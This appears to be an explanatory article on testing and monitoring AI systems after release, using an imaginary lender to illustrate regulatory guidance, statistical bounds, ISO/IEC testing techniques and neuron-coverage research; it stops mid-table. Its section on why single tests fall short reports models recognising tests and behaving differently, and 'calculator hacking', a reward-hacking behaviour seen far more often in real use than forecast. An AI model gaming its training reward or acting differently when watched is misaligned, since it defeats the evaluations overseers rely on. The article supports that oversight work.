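# Continuous testing and monitoring of AI systems, and the standards used to measure them

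## What is continuous evaluation, and why is one round of testing not enough?

Continuous evaluation means measuring an AI system repeatedly, before release and for as long as people use it, and basing some action on the results. The measurements may be scheduled or triggered by events such as an update or a series of complaints. Engineers monitored ordinary software in operation long before modern AI, and banks also monitor their statistical models. AI systems are harder to monitor, partly because their developers often cannot write down in advance what a correct output looks like.

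Suppose an imaginary lender uses AI to score loan applications. The *AI model* is the trained component that takes an applicant's income, debts and payment history and returns an estimated probability of default. The *AI system* is the whole product, including the model, the data feeds, the software that turns a score into an offer, the cut-off the lender has chosen and the staff who can overrule it. The system can fail even when the model is good. For example, if a data feed starts delivering monthly income instead of the annual income the model was built to use, every score will be wrong even though the model hasn't changed.

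### The cycle at one lender

*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued jointly in April 2026, covers most of the steps such a lender would go through.

Before release, the lender tries the model on loans it held back from training and on loans from a later period. It also needs to verify and validate the system. *Verification* checks whether the system meets its written specification, for example by refusing to score an application with no income on it. *Validation* checks whether the system does what the lender needs, for example whether the people it rates as safe repay. A system can pass verification but fail validation if the specification is wrong. (The Federal Reserve uses "validation" more broadly, for the whole review of a model's performance and limits, and says this generally comes before first use.) Validation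 depends on *ground truth*, the correct answer or real outcome against which to judge an output. The lender has ground truth for old loans because it knows whether each borrower repaid or defaulted.

The bank then releases the system in stages. The system first scores 5% of applications, with a loan officer checking every decision, then a quarter, then all of them. The guidance doesn't describe a staged release, but it suggests something similar for a bank that has to start using a model before validation is complete. The bank can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely.

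Once the system is live, the bank has to wait to learn whether its predictions were right. A borrower who will default in month 14 looks fine in month 2, and the bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. So it tracks what it can measure immediately, such as the mix of incomes, the approval rate and how often officers overrule the score. As repayments come in, it compares them with the predictions, a step known in the guidance as outcomes analysis.

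Suppose the model predicted that 4% of borrowers in one score band would default, and the bank had decided that anything above 5% should raise an alert. The actual rate turns out to be 6%. Setting the threshold beforehand matters because otherwise somebody will find a reason why 6% is fine.

The bank now has to recalibrate the model, which changes the probability attached to each score but keeps the ranking of applicants, or rebuild it. Sometimes it needs to fix the data feed or change the cut-off instead. Whatever the bank changes, it then has to rerun the old tests to look for a *regression* (a loss of performance after a change), add a new test for whatever went wrong, and go back to a staged release.

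The guidance sets no enforceable standards for US banks, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. It also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. It therefore covers the loan model but not any chatbot on the bank's website.

### What counts as monitoring

*Post-deployment monitoring* is the part of the cycle that happens once the system is in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines the term on behalf of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In its definition, "post-deployment" begins when a system enters "at least partial working operation", so the lender's 5% stage counts. "Monitoring" is any type of measurement, continuous or not, of the system and the components that interact with it directly. This excludes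 adoption rates and wider economic trends.

They held three workshops with more than 250 participants, reviewed 87 papers, and sorted their findings into six categories. The examples here apply those categories to the lender.

| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Predicted against actual defaults, month by month |
| Operational | Does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure? | Hours of downtime |
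| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | How often officers follow a score that turns out wrong |
| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Batches of near-identical applications that probe for the cut-off |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to laws, standards and policies? | Whether refusal letters give the reasons the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Whether credit dries up across whole neighbourhoods |

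Bias has no row of its own. A gap in approval rates between men and women could go under functionality, compliance or large-scale impacts, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. The scheme sorts practitioners' concerns, and most of the document catalogues gaps in current practice. A lender could address all six categories without showing that its system was safe.

### Why a single test falls short

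The most familiar reason to keep testing is that the world changes. For example, a lending model trained on data from years of low interest rates is then used to assess borrowers whose repayments have doubled. Statisticians call this kind of change drift.

The system changes too. The bank switches to another credit bureau, a supplier ships a new version, or somebody edits the standing instructions that the chatbot receives. Each change makes some of the earlier test results less reliable. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence of how much behaviour can change after release. The team, at ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in real ChatGPT conversations. The rates often varied more while a single model was in use than when OpenAI replaced it with the next. The team warns that edits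 to the standing instructions complicate this comparison. That hardly matters to a user, since the behaviour changed either way and a test on release day would have missed it.

Users also differ from testers, who tend to write or select prompts because they are difficult. One of OpenAI's regular tests consists of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues checked whether this test correctly predicted the direction of change for types of disallowed content whose real frequency later rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. It did so 54% of the time, about the same as chance. Their own method takes real conversations with the previous model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. It predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time on the same categories. Using real conversations also helps because models sometimes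 recognise a test and behave differently in it, and ordinary chat gives them fewer clues.

Even with this much better test, developers still need to measure again after release. Its forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For GPT-5.4, though, they were no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as under the preceding model, although they did better on most of the categories that changed substantially. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the way its training scored it. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which better engineering might fix, but they only discovered it by repeating the measurement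 after release.

The outputs of generative systems can also vary from one run to the next, because their wording is usually chosen partly at random. A typical loan model, by contrast, returns the same score for the same application every time. If the bank's chatbot answers some question wrongly one time in twenty, a tester who asks that question once has a 95% chance of missing the error. A tester who asks ten times still has a 60% chance of missing it (0.95¹⁰). So saying that a question was tested means little without the number of attempts.

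That leaves rare failures, where the arithmetic is least forgiving. Suppose the chatbot gets through 1,000 tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.003, or 3 in 1,000.

For *n* clean tests, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper for surgeons, credits this "rule of three" to the statistician Hanley in 1983 and recommends it to anyone who might call a technique safe because no patient has been harmed yet.

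At a million uses a day, a failure rate of 3 in 1,000 means 3,000 failures daily. That is an upper bound, and the true number may be zero, but the bank cannot tell which from 1,000 clean tests. It would need three million clean tests to lower the bound to one failure a day. The same difficulty arises with calculator hacking, a real fault. At 35.2 cases per 100,000, a sample of 1,000 representative conversations would contain no cases about 70% of the time. A tester would need roughly 8,500 conversations for a 95% chance of catching at least one.

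The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and representative of real use. They seldom are, so 3/*n* will often be too optimistic. A thousand rewordings of twenty questions provide far less evidence than a thousand independent tests. And if the prompts do not resemble what customers type, the bound applies only to prompts like those tested.

Developers can do somewhat better than counting failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each query produces a given bad behaviour, even when that probability is tiny. The highest probabilities in a sample grow predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers can extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. However, the method needs a target behaviour, so it offers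 little help with failures that nobody has thought of.

### Reports, specifications and standards

A company that wants to do all this properly will probably look for a standard. The labels are confusing because the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish several types of document with similar covers.

A full International Standard can set requirements, which an assessor can check. A Technical Specification can also set requirements but has a lower standing. ISO uses it for subjects still under technical development, or when immediate agreement on a full standard isn't possible. A Technical Report only provides information. The 2026 edition of the ISO/IEC Directives, the rulebook for the committees, states that a Technical Report shall contain "no requirements, recommendations or permissions". A Technical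 Specification needs approval from two-thirds of the committee members voting, while a Technical Report needs a simple majority.

As the European Ombudsman explains, the European Commission requests a harmonised standard from one of the recognised European standards bodies, reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, the law presumes that a manufacturer who follows the standard complies with the legislation it supports. The first harmonised standard for the EU's AI Act is EN 18286, which covers quality management for organisations that provide AI systems and was announced in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October,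 after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. Before 14 October, following it gave no presumption of conformity. The same bodies are also drafting a Technical Report on how the AI Act standards fit together, but CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* states that this report will never give a presumption of conformity.

Two ISO/IEC Technical Reports are the most relevant to the testing and measurement described above. TR 29119-11, *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (ISO/IEC, 2020), is part of a series on software testing. It mainly addresses the *test oracle* problem, which is that testers often have no way to tell whether an output is right. TR 24027 (ISO/IEC, 2021) addresses bias in AI systems and in decisions that people make with their help. It describes ways to measure bias and covers every phase of a system's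 life, including use.

People often shorten "ISO/IEC TR 24027" to "ISO/IEC 24027", which makes it sound like a full standard. iTeh's catalogue page adds to the confusion by listing the document's stage as "International Standard published", although the title page in the preview reads "Technical Report". Certification means that an assessor has checked a system against requirements, and TR 24027 has none, so no system can be certified against it. The same is true of TR 29119-11, although the word "Guidelines" in its title may suggest otherwise. A lender can truthfully say that it measured approval rates using a metric from TR 24027, and publish the figures. If its supplier offers a system "certified to ISO/IEC 24027", the lender should ask what the certificate covers.

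## How does ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 say AI systems should be tested?

ISO/IEC's *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020) is a 52-page introduction for software testers, especially those new to AI. It is part 11 of the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series, in which part 2 covers test processes and part 4 covers test techniques. It keeps the usual levels of software testing, in which testers check one component, then several together, then the whole system, and finally whether the customer can accept it. ISO/IEC considers these levels suitable for AI but gives no specific instructions for applying them, according to Johner Institute's *ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 on testing AI/ML software*, a review for medical device makers.

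ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 describes what makes AI systems hard to test, such as autonomy and outputs that vary from run to run. It then offers techniques for testing when testers don't know the correct output, and ways to measure how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a neural network.

Some terms in ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 can mislead readers with a machine learning background. The technical report defines a false positive as a test that passes when the system has failed. In most monitoring tools, a false positive is an alarm when there is no fault, which ISO/IEC calls a false negative. A lender whose supplier promises "few false positives" should ask which meaning the supplier intends.

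### The oracle problem

Testers of AI often have no oracle, meaning a way to tell whether a test has passed, and ISO/IEC considers this their main challenge. For ordinary software, the specification often serves as the oracle. For example, a tester can check a loan calculator by independently working out the monthly repayment on €10,000 at 6% over three years and comparing the results.

Suppose a tester at the lender invents an applicant and the model returns a 4.2% probability of default. Nobody knows whether it should have been 3% or 6%. Even a real borrower's outcome wouldn't show which was right, because a single default is compatible with a 4.2% risk. Repayment records can only show whether the model is right about groups of borrowers. The bank's chatbot presents a related problem, because there are hundreds of good ways to explain an overdraft fee. A tester who compares each reply with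 one stored answer will fail many correct replies.

The Johner Institute thinks ISO/IEC exaggerates the oracle problem. It argues that the maker of a system that looks for cancer in CT scans has to specify, for each test image, whether the system should find any. A maker who claimed not to know would run into problems with the body that assesses the device. That's a fair point about the test set, but the experts' labels cover only the scans in it. The oracle problem gets harder after release, because nobody has labelled the new scans that reach the hospital.

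### Black-box techniques

In black-box testing, the tester looks only at inputs and outputs. ISO/IEC describes five techniques of this kind.

*Combinatorial testing* selects inputs when there are too many to try them all. Suppose the loan application has ten settings with three possible values each. Testing every combination would take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 tests. Pairwise testing, which ISO/IEC calls the most popular form, only requires every pair of values to occur together in at least one test. The ten settings form 45 pairs, each with nine pairs of values, so there are 405 pairs of values to cover, and each test covers 45 of them.

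With four settings, nine tests are enough, instead of 81:

| Test | Employment | Term | Channel | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employed | 1 year | Branch | Car |
| 2 | Employed | 3 years | Web | Repairs |
| 3 | Employed | 5 years | Phone | Other debts |
| 4 | Self-employed | 1 year | Web | Other debts |
| 5 | Self-employed | 3 years | Phone | Car |
| 6 | Self-employed | 5 years | Branch | Repairs |
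| 7 | Retired | 1 year | Phone | Repairs |
| 8 | Retired | 3 years | Branch | Other debts |
| 9 | Retired | 5 years | Web | Car |

Any two columns contain all nine pairs of values. For ten settings, ordinary software tools find a suitable set of fewer than 20 tests.

The tests can still miss a fault that appears only when three particular values occur together, because ten settings have 3,240 three-way combinations and 20 tests can cover at most 2,400 of them. The lender also has to group income, which can take any value, into a few bands. Johner Institute complains that ISO/IEC doesn't explain whether or how the technique would work for images. The technique also gives the tester no way to tell which of the 20 outputs are right.

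*Back-to-back testing* gets around this by comparing the system with another version of it, which serves as a *pseudo-oracle*. The second version could be an older system or one that an independent team built. If the lender runs 1,000 old applications through its new model and its previous scorecard, and gets different results for 30, staff examine only those 30.

Agreement between the two versions is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both can make the same mistake. If each version makes the wrong decision on 2% of applications and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on only 0.04%. If both learned from the same mislabelled records, they may be wrong on the same 2%, and the comparison will find none of these errors. ISO/IEC accordingly defines a pseudo-oracle as an "independently derived" variant, a description that hardly fits two models that share training data.

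*A/B testing* uses statistics to determine which of two versions performs better. Suppose the bank randomly assigns 5,000 customers to its current chatbot and 5,000 to a new one, and the share who don't need to phone afterwards is 78% with the current chatbot and 80% with the new one. If the two chatbots were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time. With 500 customers in each group, it would arise more than 40% of the time. The bank doesn't need to know the correct reply to any question, but it does need a measure of success that it trusts. The share who don't phone could be misleading, because it may include customers who have given up.

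*Metamorphic testing* uses a known relation between two outputs in place of a known correct output. For the lender, suppose a higher score means a safer borrower. One sensible relation is that a higher income, all else equal, should not lower the score. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Score an application with an income of €30,000. The result is 640.
2. Copy the application and change the income to €36,000.
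3. Score the copy. Anything from 640 upwards passes. A score of 625 fails.

If the result is 625, at least one of the two scores must be wrong, although the tester can't tell which. ISO/IEC calls the original application the source test case and the altered one the follow-up test case.

Testers need to choose the relation carefully. If the form also contains a ratio of debt to income, the tester has to recalculate it, or the figures in the copy will contradict each other. The lender might also have a good reason to distrust an implausibly high income. A model that gives everybody a score of 600 passes every time, so metamorphic testing can expose faults but can't show that the scores are good. Other relations can catch some of the faults that this one misses. For example, listing an applicant's debts in a different order shouldn't change the score.

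In *exploratory testing*, a person designs each test based on the result of the last one. A tester asks the chatbot about an overdraft fee, notices that it quotes a different amount once the customer mentions being a student, and then tries pensioners, joint accounts and other languages. A script written in advance would not have included this sequence of tests. The results depend heavily on the tester, and another tester might not reproduce them, so the bank should add any failing conversation to the tests it reruns after each change.

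These techniques still appear in more recent guidance from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which certifies testers. Its announcement of the *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* (2026) lists metamorphic, A/B and back-to-back testing among the ways to test a model. For generative AI, it highlights exploratory testing and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

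### Using the techniques on live traffic

Several of the techniques also work after release, when correct answers are scarcest.

| Technique | What decides whether a test passes | Use after release |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial | Nothing, since it only selects inputs | Rerun the same set after each change |
| Back-to-back | Agreement with another version | A second version scores real applications without affecting decisions |
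| A/B | A measured outcome in each group | Runs on real users by design |
| Metamorphic | The relation between two outputs | Score altered copies of real applications |
| Exploratory | The tester's judgement | Probe a separate copy, starting from recent complaints |

Metamorphic testing is probably the most useful technique for the lender. The lender can copy each day's applications, raise the incomes by 10% and count the copies whose scores fall. It gets the result the same evening instead of waiting 14 months for defaults. The rule of three also applies, so if none of 10,000 independent copies has a lower score, the true rate of such falls is probably below 3 in 10,000 for applications of that kind.

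The copies have to be harmless, though. Scoring an application twice does little harm, but a system that can make payments might pay twice, so the bank would have to send the second request to a simulated account.

### Looking inside a neural network

White-box testing uses the model's internals, so a lender that only rents access to a supplier's model usually can't do it. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron combines numbers from the previous layer, applies a formula called an activation function, and passes on the result, called its activation value.

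Testers of ordinary software often measure how many lines of code their tests have run, because a test can't reveal a fault in a line that never ran. For neural networks this means little, since a few inputs run nearly all the code whatever the network has learned. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage as an alternative. It is the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold *t*:

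coverage = (neurons whose activation exceeds *t* in at least one test) ÷ (all neurons)

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates how coverage depends on the activation threshold, using a network of six neurons with activations scaled from 0 to 1. One input pushes four neurons above 0 but only one above 0.75. A tester can therefore raise coverage from 17% to 67% by lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0, without running another test.

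Neuron coverage also depends on the network. In *DeepXplore*, the same 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered 57.7% of the neurons in one network, 76.4% in another and 83.6% in a third.

ISO/IEC sets the activation threshold at zero for neuron coverage, and calls the measure *threshold coverage* when the tester picks a threshold between 0 and 1. *Sign change coverage* is the share of neurons that take both positive and negative values across all the tests, with zero counted as negative. Other measures are based on the size of a change in activation and on whole layers.

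*Sign-sign coverage* is the most demanding. ISO/IEC requires testers to show, for each neuron, that changing its sign flips exactly one neuron in the next layer while the others there keep their signs. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a different version, in which the other neurons in the first of the two layers must stay unchanged. This makes it easier to credit the flip to a single neuron, but it requires comparing every test with every other test, so the amount of computation grows quickly as tests are added.

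The zero threshold also doesn't suit every network. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as designed primarily for ReLU networks, whose neurons output zero unless their input is positive. Johner Institute points out that the definition fails for the sigmoid, another common activation function. A sigmoid's output is always above zero, so a single test would give 100% coverage of a network of sigmoid neurons.

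### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Harel-Canada and colleagues published their experiments in November 2020, the same month TR 29119-11 appeared. They used eight networks, which recognised handwritten digits, classified small photographs or predicted steering angles from road images. To produce faults, they used two adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly so that the network gets it wrong. They then added a term to each attack that rewarded more evenly spread neuron activity, which raised coverage. They generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each.

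For each network, attack and threshold, they calculated the correlation between coverage and the share of images that fooled the network. Only 2 of the 64 results showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 were negative. For their other two criteria, the correlation was strong and positive in 1 of 64 results for how natural the images looked, and in 3 of 64 for how evenly the network's predictions were spread across categories. Some categories activate more neurons than others, so trying to increase coverage skewed the predictions towards those categories.

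As Harel-Canada and colleagues gave coverage more weight, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% to 35%. Part of that drop comes from the method, because an attack that also has to spread neuron activity has less freedom to fool the network. Still, the drop makes coverage a poor target for generating tests that find faults. The researchers warn against making coverage *the* objective, though they don't call it useless.

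*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) gives a likely reason why earlier results had looked better. Researchers had often produced their high-coverage tests by searching for adversarial examples, and that search probably found the faults and increased coverage as a side effect.

Many researchers responded by inventing finer measures. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) catalogues dozens of criteria, including several from 2023 and 2024. One prominent example, NLC, uses no thresholds and measures how much the activations in each layer vary and how much they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found a basic problem with this approach, which is that adding tests can lower the coverage. If two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the variance is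 100. Adding two more tests, at +5 and −5, lowers it to 62.5.

The inventors of NLC proposed counting a test only when it raises the total, but this makes the final value depend on the order of the tests. Starting with ±5 gives 62.5, while starting with ±10 gives 100. In experiments, Kim and colleagues found that the order alone could lower NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

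They also question whether coverage should be judged by the faults it finds. A test set made up entirely of edge cases may reveal many faults while covering little of what the system normally does. This is a reasonable defence of using coverage to show what remains untested, but it works better for ordinary code, where an unexecuted line is clearly untested. It is much less clear what a tester has missed when a neuron does not activate.

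Most of this work concerned images. In October 2026, Ren and colleagues tested seven coverage criteria on language models. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two versions of each, one with small changes that left the model's answer the same (such as "Htow" for "How") and one with small changes that made the answer wrong (such as "medicwne" for "medicine"). If coverage tracked faults, the second version should have raised it much more than the first.

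The texts that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage on average than the harmless ones. For one family of models, a criterion that counts neurons pushed outside their training range rose by 0.198 with the texts that caused errors and by 0.193 with the harmless typos. Coverage rose mostly because the text was new, whether or not the model got it wrong.

Coverage was somewhat more useful as a guide for generating tests. Random changes to texts produced 1,589 errors in 10,000 attempts. Keeping the changes that raised plain neuron coverage produced 1,604, almost no improvement, while combining three criteria produced 2,045, or 29% more than random changes. This result is compatible with the 2020 study, because that study started from attacks that already used detailed knowledge of the network, whereas even a weak signal can improve on random changes. The extra computing time was about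 four minutes for classification and more than two hours for text generation.

Ren and colleagues also report that coverage reflected how varied a test set was in 44 of 56 cases. This figure depends on their assumption that 5,000 different texts must score higher than many slightly altered copies of a few texts. Kim and colleagues had criticised this assumption in the work on NLC, since a network can respond very differently to slightly altered inputs. The evidence that coverage detects missing categories is stronger (30 of 33 cases), though a tester with labelled data could count the categories instead.

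The largest model in the study had 7 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems, so coverage might behave differently in those systems. But the lender can learn almost nothing about how often a model is wrong from a supplier's claim of 95% neuron coverage.

### Updates, self-learning systems and the document's status

TR 29119-11 gives the least detail on what happens after release. In its table of contents, maintenance testing shares page 29 with six other headings, model updates share page 30 with four, and self-learning systems share page 26 with four. No heading mentions monitoring. Johner Institute found that the chapter that includes model updates has only two or three fairly general sentences on each aspect of machine learning. That leaves little room for guidance on how often to retest, how many test cases to use or what result should trigger action.

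The definitions do cover systems that change. ISO/IEC defines drift as changes in a model's behaviour over time, and notes that these changes typically make predictions less accurate and may require retraining. A *self-learning system* changes its own behaviour through trial and error. If the lender's chatbot learned from customers' reactions this way, the version in use on Friday might differ from the one that passed its tests on Monday.

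The bank would then have to repeat its tests on a schedule, even when nobody had deliberately updated anything. Metamorphic relations suit this well because they still apply after the model learns, when a stored list of expected scores would be out of date. For example, a higher income still shouldn't lower the score.

The Johner Institute concludes that TR 29119-11 doesn't describe the state of the art and that auditors shouldn't ask for it. The institute has a stake in this because it publishes its own guidelines, but its criticism seems right for a team that needs a monitoring plan. The black-box techniques in TR 29119-11 are still a good starting point if the team works out the details itself.

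ISO/IEC carried out a periodic review of TR 29119-11 from 15 October 2025 to 5 March 2026. Its catalogue still lists the 2020 edition as published, at stage 90.60, "Close of review", which comes before a decision to confirm, revise or withdraw a document. The edition therefore remains current for now. For requirements, the newer ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 is a better source. It applies the 29119 series to AI according to the risks involved, as iTeh Standards' *Overview of testing AI systems* explains.

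## How are testing standards being rewritten for today's AI systems?

In November 2025, ISO/IEC published TS 42119-2, *Overview of testing AI systems*, part of a new 42119 series on testing AI. It sets requirements, whereas TR 29119-11 contains only advice. The ISO/IEC subcommittees for software engineering (SC 7) and AI (SC 42) prepared it jointly.

Three of the requirements in the preview of TS 42119-2 on iTeh Standards apply to the whole process. An organisation that follows it has to test its AI systems in accordance with ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-2, document the tests in accordance with 29119-3, and determine how to treat each identified risk that testing can address. An assessor could check all three at the lender by asking for the test plan, the list of risks and a record of how it decided to treat each risk.

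These requirements govern how the lender tests its model but set no minimum for how good the model must be. The lender can even decide not to test for a risk if it makes more sense to accept the risk, transfer it to someone else or prepare a contingency plan.

In the sentence that matters most for continuous evaluation, ISO/IEC calls it "essential" to monitor a model in production by periodically repeating its initial tests. But the sentence doesn't use "shall", the word that marks a requirement in ISO documents, so an assessor would struggle to fail a lender on that sentence alone.

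### From a risk to a test

The method in TS 42119-2 starts with a list of risks. The tester rates each one by likelihood and severity, then chooses a test level (which part of the system to test), a test type (which property to check) and a technique for creating test cases.

Two levels of testing are specific to AI, and testers usually carry them out after testing individual units of code and before testing how components work together. *Data quality testing* examines the data used to produce the model, including whether the data are representative, the features valid and the labels right. The labels need checking because what ISO/IEC call "ground truth" is the value attached to an item, which may not match the real world. *Model testing* examines the trained model, including its performance and robustness.

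Suppose the lender worries that its model misjudges self-employed applicants. It could proceed as follows:

1. Locate the risk. The likely source is the training data, because only 4% of the past loans went to self-employed borrowers, who make up 14% of current applicants.
2. Rate the risk. With so little data, errors are likely. They are also costly, since the lender will lose money or turn away good borrowers.
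3. Choose the levels. The lender needs data quality testing for the loan records and model testing for the scores.
4. Choose the types. It will test whether the records are representative and whether the predicted default rates are correct.
5. Choose a technique. *Equivalence partitioning* divides inputs into groups that the system should handle in the same way, here employed, self-employed and retired applicants. Coverage is the share of groups with at least one test, so the lender needs all three.
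6. Set a limit and run the tests. The lender decides that actual defaults in any group may exceed predicted defaults by at most 20%.

The data fail immediately, at 4% against 14%. To test the model, the lender takes 1,000 later loans to self-employed borrowers. The model predicted 50 defaults, but 74 occurred, 48% more than predicted. If the predictions were right and the borrowers defaulted independently, the chance of 74 or more defaults would be less than one in a thousand. A recession could also raise defaults in every group, so the lender should check whether the other groups show the same excess.

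ISO/IEC warns that treating one risk can create or worsen another. For example, if a lender gives self-employed borrowers more weight in training, its scores for employees may become less accurate. The lender therefore has to retest the scores for every group, and repeating that test each quarter would give it a monitoring programme.

### A checklist of properties

Testers can only test for risks they have identified, so ISO/IEC suggests using checklists based on quality characteristics, including those in ISO/IEC 25059, a 2023 standard that extends the general quality model for software to AI. The standard covers both the product (such as its correctness, reliability and security) and the results of using it (such as users' trust and freedom from risk). For AI, it adds properties such as robustness, transparency and *intervenability*, meaning whether an operator can step in to prevent harm.

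For the bank's chatbot, the checklist might lead to these tests:

| Property | Question | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | Does it quote the right overdraft fee? | Questions with known answers |
| Robustness | Does a typo change the fee it quotes? | Pairs of questions with and without typos |
| Functional adaptability | Does it cope when customers start asking about a new product? | Recent questions, graded every month |
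| Transparency | Do customers know that they are dealing with AI? | A short survey after the conversation |
| Intervenability | Can staff stop it in the middle of a conversation? | A timed drill |

ISO/IEC's *Guidance for quality evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems* (TS 25058, 2024) explains how to evaluate each property. It leaves out exact measurements and thresholds because these depend on the system. It recommends checking functional correctness on production data, which is a form of monitoring.

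TS 25058 also recommends that AI systems adapt to changes in production data, either by learning continuously or through automated retraining. Each update produces an untested version of the system, so a lender that follows this advice needs automated tests that can stop a retrained model from going live.

ISO/IEC has marked TS 25058 for revision. 25059 also has a new draft, *Quality models for AI systems*, from CEN, one of the European standards bodies. The European enquiry on the draft closed in March 2026, and CEN plans to publish the final version in July 2027.

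### The unfinished parts of the series

TS 42119-2 applies to any type of AI system. In mid-2026, ISO/IEC was still working on three further parts that cover narrower subjects.

| Part | Subject | Stated content | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Verification and validation analysis | Approaches and guidance | Second draft up for approval in February 2026, still a draft in August |
| 7 | Red teaming | Guidance | Project approved in April 2025, still at that stage in August 2026 |
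| 8 | Generative systems that take text and return text | Requirements and guidance | Working-group draft by June 2026 |

Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems*, covers three approaches that complement testing. *Formal methods* prove mathematically that a system has some property. *Simulation* suits systems such as self-driving cars, which engineers can't try out in every kind of weather and traffic. *Evaluation* includes statistical analysis and benchmarks. ISO/IEC put a final draft to the vote in July 2025 and referred it back to the committee that October. It registered a second draft for approval in February 2026 and still offered it as a draft in August.

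The 2025 draft has an annex on calibration error, which is useful to the lender. A common way to calculate it is to group predictions into bands and average the gap between predicted and actual rates, weighting each band by its number of cases. Suppose 800 borrowers have a predicted default rate of 2% and an actual rate of 3%, and another 200 have a predicted rate of 10% and an actual rate of 14%. The calibration error is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 percentage points. The lender can track this number over time, but a large error in a small band may not be visible in the average.

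ISO/IEC's *Red teaming*, part 7, will cover how to plan an assessment, choose lines of attack, report the findings and fit red teaming into a system's life cycle. Its scope mentions guidance and recommendations but no requirements.

Part 8 concerns the chatbot. Singapore proposed it, and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes it as the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI. ISO/IEC's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI* will contain both requirements and guidance, and cover how to analyse and document results. The proposal limits red teaming to attacks through prompts and leaves out others, such as corrupting the training data (data poisoning).

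In the proposal, ISO/IEC also rules out specific numbers, such as a minimum number of prompts. That's defensible, because the right number depends on how rare and how harmful a failure is. But it means two companies could both follow part 8 even if one tried 50 prompts and the other 50,000. The scope is also narrow for systems that do more than write. If a bank's chatbot can move money between accounts, the bank will need other tests for those actions.

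### How many questions, and how many runs?

Government measurement bodies are developing more detailed advice on quantitative testing. In January 2026, NIST released a draft of voluntary practices, AI 800-2, for public comment. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three sections, which cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results.

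In July 2026 NAAIMES, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which is aimed at outside evaluators. It recommends running each question several times and reporting results with error bars. A model's answers can vary even at "temperature zero", a setting meant to remove randomness from its choice of words. One possible cause is how the provider batches requests.

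Repeating questions and adding new ones reduce different kinds of uncertainty. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on the wider population of similar questions. The bank mostly cares about generalized accuracy because its customers won't ask exactly the questions in the test.

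Suppose there are *n* questions and the chatbot answers each one *k* times. Let *B* be the variance between questions (some are harder than others) and *W* the average variance within a question (the chatbot sometimes gets the same one right and sometimes wrong). Then:

variance of the score as an estimate of generalized accuracy = (*B* + *W*/*k*) ÷ *n*

For benchmark accuracy, *B* drops out because the questions are fixed. If the chatbot scores 80%, with *B* = 0.10 and *W* = 0.06, the standard errors in percentage points are:

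| Test | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
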